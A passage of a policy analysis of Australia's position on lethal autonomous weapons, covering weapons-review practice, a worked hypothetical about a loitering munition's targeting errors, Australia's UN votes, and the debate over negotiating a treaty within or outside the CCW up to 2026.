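The Australian Human Rights Commission criticised the reviews more fully. It called them a critical safeguard but said they lacked transparency and accountability. It objected that the results are secret, that no mechanism makes states carry out reviews, and that the process depends on good faith. Drawing on a British House of Lords report of December 2023, it added that few states have the capacity to review weapons, that there is no binding guidance on how to do so, and that a review can become out of date when a system learns from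 new data.

Australia seems to be among the more conscientious states, so some of this criticism only partly applies to it. In April 2024 its military lawyers convened officials and experts from eight countries in Sydney to compare methods for reviewing autonomous weapons. According to a summary of the meeting reproduced in *Weapons* by the legal blog barnoldlaw (2024), the practice of reviews "remains far from universal". The eight countries included Britain, the United States and Singapore, but not Russia or China. Careful work by Australian lawyers does not protect anyone from a weapon that another state has approved carelessly or never reviewed.

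The campaign group Article 36, named after the provision, has worked with Harvard's human rights clinic on ways to improve weapons reviews. They suggest publishing some results, involving several disciplines, reopening a review when evidence of harm appears and giving independent bodies a role in enforcement. Australia could adopt most of these measures without a treaty. The group still wants states to discuss reviews separately from autonomous weapons, presumably so that better reviews do not replace limits on the weapons.

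### If the law already forbids them

After hearing both sides, the subcommittee agreed with the government. In 2024 it concluded that current law, Article 36 in particular, was adequate, and that state responsibility would still apply where no individual was responsible. Liivoja had told it that the existing rules are "in principle, capable of dealing with all kinds of new technologies", though many might need fresh interpretation. The subcommittee said the evidence had persuaded it but did not explain why it gave Liivoja's evidence more weight than the Commission's.

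Liivoja's research group was willing to criticise Defence, and told the same inquiry that Defence's AI policy had been "confused and convoluted". But there are few specialists in this field, and they work closely together. Colonel Damian Copeland, Sanders's co-author in 2020, chaired the Sydney meeting, and Liivoja and Sanders helped write the report on it. They know far more than Byrne about how reviews work, but they may also be more inclined than an outsider to believe that reviews can be made to work.

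One of Byrne's own arguments could support the government's case. In 2020 she said that nobody had yet fielded a killer robot because such systems "would obviously be breaking international humanitarian law". If so, the law was already working as a ban, and a treaty would only repeat it. Caldwell used the same inference against the government, arguing that if Defence's reviews are honest, Australia will never deploy a fully autonomous weapon and so should have no difficulty ruling them out.

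Some autonomous weapons can probably comply with the law in some circumstances, so both versions go too far in assuming that they never can. Governments will disagree about which ones can comply and when. The general rules leave each government to decide for itself, often in secret, whereas a treaty could settle some of these questions in advance for every state that joined. Landmines are a fair comparison, because many armies considered their mines lawful under the existing rule against indiscriminate attacks until a treaty settled the question for its members.

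The International Committee of the Red Cross, which promotes and helps to develop humanitarian law, also wants new rules. The Strategist reported that the Red Cross had earlier urged states to settle what type and degree of human control the law requires. In May 2021 it went further and recommended banning unpredictable autonomous weapons and those that target people, and limiting the rest. Byrne cited that position a month later, and her campaign's treaty has much the same structure. A United Nations (2019) working paper gives a technical reason for such limits. All autonomous weapons are somewhat unpredictable because they react to their surroundings, and machine learning adds further unpredictability. The Red Cross's support matters because it has no general interest in calling humanitarian law inadequate. However, its objection to weapons that target people is partly ethical, and a lawyer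 can accept its argument about unpredictability without accepting that ban.

A treaty would leave some problems with the reviews unsolved. Governments would still interpret "meaningful human control" for themselves, and without inspections, other parties would still have to trust them to comply. The Commission's points about secrecy and enforcement therefore support a treaty only if it includes a way to check compliance.

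### A hypothetical munition

Suppose Australia wants to buy a loitering munition that finds and attacks military vehicles by itself. In tests, its software recognises 95 per cent of military vehicles and mistakes 2 per cent of civilian ones for military. The lawyers easily decide that it is a weapon, so the result of their review depends on its normal use.

Over a stretch of desert with 20 military vehicles and 50 civilian ones, the software would select about 19 military vehicles and one civilian vehicle as targets. On a highway with 20 military vehicles and 1,000 civilian ones, the same software would select 19 military vehicles and 20 civilian ones, so more than half of its targets would be unlawful. A careful reviewer would probably approve the munition for places with little civilian traffic, and commanders would write limits on area and flight time into their targeting directives. Even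 for the desert, the reviewer would still have to decide whether it is acceptable for one target in 20 to be civilian, and humanitarian law sets no numerical limit.

If the manufacturer changed only the software, so that the munition attacked people carrying rifles, Australian practice would treat this as a material modification that needs a new review. Even if the software recognised rifles perfectly, it would attack a farmer guarding livestock and the curious child Byrne describes. It might also attack a wounded soldier with a rifle still slung over his shoulder, although the law protects him once he is out of the fight. Australian lawyers might reject this version or approve it for an isolated trench that only enemy soldiers occupy. Another country's lawyers might approve it for a city, and neither government would have to publish its reasons.

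The treaty the campaign proposes could still allow the version that targets vehicles, within limits much like those the careful reviewer would have set, but every party would have the same duty. The version that targets people would be illegal everywhere, including over the trench. The ban might protect no civilians there, so the case for it rests on the belief that a machine should not choose which person to kill. A legal review cannot settle whether that belief is right, but Wong's sentence, taken literally, affirms it.

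## Australia's UN votes and its preference for the Geneva forum

Australia voted for the General Assembly's resolutions on autonomous weapons in 2023, 2024 and 2025. Byrne's complaint about 2025 is that Australia voted yes in New York and then held back in Geneva, where the GGE was working on its "rolling text", the chair's successive drafts of elements for a possible instrument.

### What Australia voted for

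The table gives the results in the full Assembly, with the First Committee's result added for 2025.

| Resolution | Yes–no–abstain | Australia | What the Assembly asked for |
|---|---|---|---|
| 78/241 (December 2023) | 152–4–11 | Yes | A report on states' views, and an agenda item at the next session |
| 79/62 (December 2024) | 166–3–15 | Yes | Informal consultations in New York, open to every UN member |
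| 80/57 (December 2025) | 164–6–7 | Yes in the First Committee (156–5–8) | CCW parties to work towards completing the GGE's elements, "with a view to future negotiation" |

Human Rights Watch's *Killer Robots UN Vote Should Spur Treaty Negotiations* (2024) gives the 2023 total, United Nations voting records give the later plenary totals, and Byrne reports Australia's committee vote in 2025. The First Committee voted again in October 2026. The headline figure in Stop Killer Robots' *163 states support UNGA resolution on autonomous weapons* counts the states in favour but does not show whether Australia was one of them.

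These votes required little of Australia. The report that the Assembly requested in 2023 drew on 58 submissions from governments. In May 2025, 96 states attended the consultations it had arranged in 2024. Later in 2025 the Assembly arranged no more consultations and only encouraged states to "conduct further exchanges". Stop Killer Robots' *156 states support UNGA resolution on autonomous weapons* (2025) describes that year's text as "a modest approach" and expresses regret that it did not launch negotiations. The preamble of the draft before the UN General Assembly reaffirmed that nobody may use a weapon that cannot comply with humanitarian law, which Australia already says about its own weapons. Only the words "with a view to future negotiation" went further, because a government that voted for them accepted, at least formally, that the GGE's work should lead to negotiations.

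A yes vote in 2024 was weak evidence that a state supported a treaty. Australia, the United States and Britain all voted yes, although Byrne counts them among the few states that reject one. Only Russia, Belarus and North Korea voted no. China, India and Israel abstained, as did Ukraine, Poland, Romania and the three Baltic states. Australia was therefore more accommodating than several of its European partners, but no more so than the United States, whose influence Byrne suspects.

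Sponsorship is a slightly better guide to a government's position than its vote, because governments usually sponsor texts they actively want. Austria put forward the 2025 resolution with 30 co-sponsors, including New Zealand, the Philippines, Kiribati, Tonga and Vanuatu, but not Australia. Byrne says that Australia did co-sponsor a resolution that year on the responsible military use of AI, and that states have agreed only on general principles in that area.

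### After the 2025 vote

In September 2025 Brazil told the GGE, on behalf of 42 countries, that the rolling text was unfinished but already a sufficient basis for negotiations. The 42 said they were ready to start negotiating within the CCW and invited the other parties to support them, according to Automated Decision Research's *Over 70 states now support elements work at CCW GGE* (2026), a tally by the campaign's own monitoring team. Brazil resubmitted the declaration, by then backed by 44 countries, as a working paper for the annual meeting of CCW parties on 12 November, six days after the First Committee's vote.

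In Byrne's view, Australia was insisting on the CCW as the forum while declining to support the next step there. Her main evidence is that Australia had not supported that step, even though it had told the General Assembly in October that it wanted to work with other countries to "contemplate next steps" for the GGE. She also quotes a statement by a group of states, including Australia, that any negotiations must take place within the CCW and "must not prejudge the nature of their outcome".

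Byrne could have argued this point more strongly, because Brazil's paper appears to meet both of the group's conditions. It called for negotiations within the CCW and for "an instrument", without saying that the instrument must be binding. Automated Decision Research notes that some states that later took the same position had never explicitly supported a legal instrument. Australia could probably have signed without giving up its doubts about new law, and it had two months to consider the wording.

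Still, 84 of the 128 parties had not signed the paper either, and many of them must have favoured a treaty, since the same monitors count 130 states that do. A government might also reasonably have wanted the GGE, which had two sessions left in its mandate, to finish its text first. Australia's absence from the list shows that it was not in a hurry, but doesn't prove that it was trying to prevent negotiations.

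Byrne also complained that Australia was "very brief" on autonomous weapons at the 2025 General Assembly and discussed only the GGE's work, not the weapons themselves. Australia was more vocal in Geneva, where Automated Decision Research recorded only five countries speaking more often at the GGE's March 2026 session: Russia, Austria, Pakistan, the United States and Brazil. That count is consistent with the government's claim that it takes the Geneva talks seriously, but it doesn't show whether Australia was helping or obstructing them.

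SafeGround has separately accused Australia of helping to narrow the 2024 resolution before the vote. Australia certainly liked one limit in the text, since its delegate later welcomed the sponsors' assurance that the New York consultations would support the GGE's mandate, but that doesn't show Australia demanded it. Delegations bargain over drafts mostly in private, and one would expect a state to vote yes whether it had won concessions or asked for none. To prove the accusation, SafeGround would need an earlier draft with Australia's amendments, or an explanation of vote in which Australia took credit for the change. Without either, it remains an allegation, and Byrne's case about 2025 doesn't depend on it.

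### Australia's case for Geneva

Australia already preferred the GGE in 2023, when it told the First Committee that it remained committed to the group and wanted it to continue, according to the UN General Assembly's record of the meeting. It explained this preference most fully on 12 May 2025, in a statement on behalf of 21 states at the New York consultations. The Australian Mission to the United Nations published the statement.

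The delegate said that the GGE had the military, technical and legal expertise for such complex issues. It does, but governments employ those experts and could send them to New York.

The argument about membership is better. The 21 states called the GGE the best chance of an outcome that "could achieve universal acceptance by States". The CCW is far from universal, and states outside it may attend as observers but have no part in decisions. But its parties include the United States, Russia, China, India and Israel, the five countries Byrne names as pushing ahead with the weapons. A treaty without them would not restrict the most advanced programmes. It would also bind Australia but not its main ally, so the argument may be partly self-interested.

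The 21 states also warned that a process outside the GGE "would take us backwards rather than forwards". The New York consultations went ahead, and the GGE still agreed its text 16 months later. This is limited evidence against the warning, because the consultations were brief and their sponsors had designed them to support the GGE. A rival negotiation could disrupt the GGE more. Small delegations would struggle to staff both, and a government that disliked the draft in one forum could say it preferred to wait for the other.

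### Consensus and the landmine treaty

Critics of the Geneva forum usually object to its consensus rule. Panama's delegate told a preparatory meeting for the CCW review conference in September 2026 that states were using consensus "as a power of a veto", according to the United Nations transcript.

A determined government has many procedural opportunities to use that power. At the same meeting, Russia agreed to confirm the rules of procedure only on the understanding that non-governmental groups would speak within their specialities and make no accusations against states. If they ignored this, Russia said, the decision would be "null and void". The CCW's annual meeting the previous November had gone worse. The parties struggled to find a country willing to chair it, as Stop Killer Robots' *Will states take the next step in 2026?* (2025) recounts, and cut a three-day agenda down to administrative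 decisions. The meeting lasted 31 minutes, according to Reaching Critical Will's *CCW Report*.

This affected Australia too. In the working paper it submitted afterwards, Australia (2025) regretted the shortened meeting and wrote that "obstructionist tactics" must cease. A few paragraphs later, it wrote that it was "convinced that the CCW is equipped to address new weapons technologies". These views are hard to reconcile. The CCW may still produce a treaty even though it cannot hold its own annual debate, but only if the obstructing states want one.

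In her February 2026 article, Byrne does not ask Australia to leave Geneva, but she lists landmines and cluster munitions among the weapons that countries have agreed treaties on. States concluded both of those bans outside the CCW. Her campaign, Stop Killer Robots, was more explicit in 2025, when it wrote that a treaty is "ultimately more important than the forum in which negotiations are mandated".

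The landmine case is the clearest precedent for negotiating a weapons ban outside the CCW. In May 1996 the CCW parties tightened their protocol on mines but did not ban anti-personnel mines, because several military powers would not agree. That October Canada invited willing governments to negotiate a ban and sign it by the end of the following year. They met in Oslo in September 1997 under rules that allowed a two-thirds vote, so no single state could block the treaty. In December 122 states signed it in Ottawa.

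Australia was one of the 122, and in its November 2025 working paper it reaffirmed its "unwavering commitment" to ending the suffering that these mines cause. The government therefore cannot easily argue that a treaty made outside the CCW is a step backwards in principle. Such a treaty also does not have to end military cooperation with the United States. The 2008 convention on cluster munitions, which Australia also joined, expressly allows its parties to operate alongside states that have not joined.

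The landmine ban is an imperfect precedent, however, because the United States, Russia, China and India never joined it. In 2025 Finland, Poland and the three Baltic states gave notice that they were leaving it, mainly out of fear of Russia. All five had joined Australia's statement that May in favour of the GGE. Governments that will not give up landmines while Russia keeps them are unlikely to give up autonomous weapons while Russia keeps those. A treaty without the major powers could still restrain its members and shame some outsiders, as the landmine ban has done, but the 21 states were right that it would achieve something different from a treaty that Russia and the United States had accepted.

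### The text of September 2026

The GGE achieved more by the end of its mandate than its critics had reason to expect. Its consensus report of September 2026 contained the characterization and a set of elements for an instrument. At the preparatory meeting that began a few days later, India said the elements followed a "two-tier approach" of prohibitions and regulations. The campaign and the Red Cross want rules with the same basic structure.

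China, India and Israel had abstained on the 2024 General Assembly resolution and Russia had voted against it, yet none of them blocked the text in Geneva. This is good evidence for Australia's view of the forum, because no General Assembly vote could have secured that result.

But a state can be part of a consensus without actively supporting it. According to The Express Tribune's *UN agrees text on lethal autonomous weapons* (2026), the Dutch foreign minister, Tom Berendsen, announced that "128 states have reached consensus". Only 53 states had spoken in their own name by the last morning of the session. The others may have agreed, spoken through a group, or not objected.

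The states that spoke in the opening debate of the preparatory meeting drew different conclusions from the text. Israel stressed that the text did not prejudge the nature of any outcome. The United States praised the progress on how existing humanitarian law applies. Cuba thought existing law insufficient and wanted immediate negotiations on a binding instrument. Norway and Brazil complained of shortcomings but considered the text good enough to negotiate from. New Zealand called for a binding framework. Australia and Britain did not speak in the debate.

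Automated Decision Research now counted 76 states ready to negotiate on the basis of the GGE's elements. Seventy of them were CCW parties, a majority of the 128. It is unclear whether Australia had joined them since the previous November. These states had endorsed drafts from before the final bargaining, so the count may not reflect support for the finished text. Brazil and Norway evidently thought that text was weaker, though they still wanted to use it.

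Although the CCW works by consensus, Article 8 of the convention allows a majority of the parties to have a conference convened on a new protocol. The Palestinian delegate proposed this as a fallback if the review conference failed to agree on negotiations, and Panama also pointed to the article. The conference would probably still need consensus to adopt anything, so Russia could block the protocol, but it could not stop the others from starting work on one. Australia would find this option awkward to refuse, since the talks would stay within the CCW and the major powers would be invited.

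### The mandate after 2026

The GGE's mandate ended in 2026, and the parties had to decide whether and how to continue its work at the review conference scheduled for 16–20 November. At the preparatory meeting, Austria, Brazil and Norway wanted a mandate to negotiate. France asked for a mandate "to discuss a future instrument", and the United States asked for one that "builds upon" the GGE's work. Russia offered only to continue discussing separate questions.

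Australia can fairly say that its patience with the Geneva forum produced results, since states agreed on a set of elements and the countries with the most advanced weapons took part. The GGE's report is also consistent with the two conditions that Australia's group set in late 2025, that the work stay in the CCW and that it not prejudge the nature of an instrument.

Critics of the forum can answer that it has produced elements but not yet rules. The UN Secretary-General had called for a binding instrument by 2026, but when the GGE finished in September of that year, the legal form of its text was still undecided. Meanwhile, companies and armed forces had kept developing the weapons.

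Negotiations would make it harder for Australia to keep its position vague. Delegates drafting rules have to choose between "shall" and "should", so Australia would have to take a side on specific wording. If most parties wanted a binding protocol and one or two blocked it, Australia would also have to decide whether to join the majority outside the CCW, as it did over landmines.
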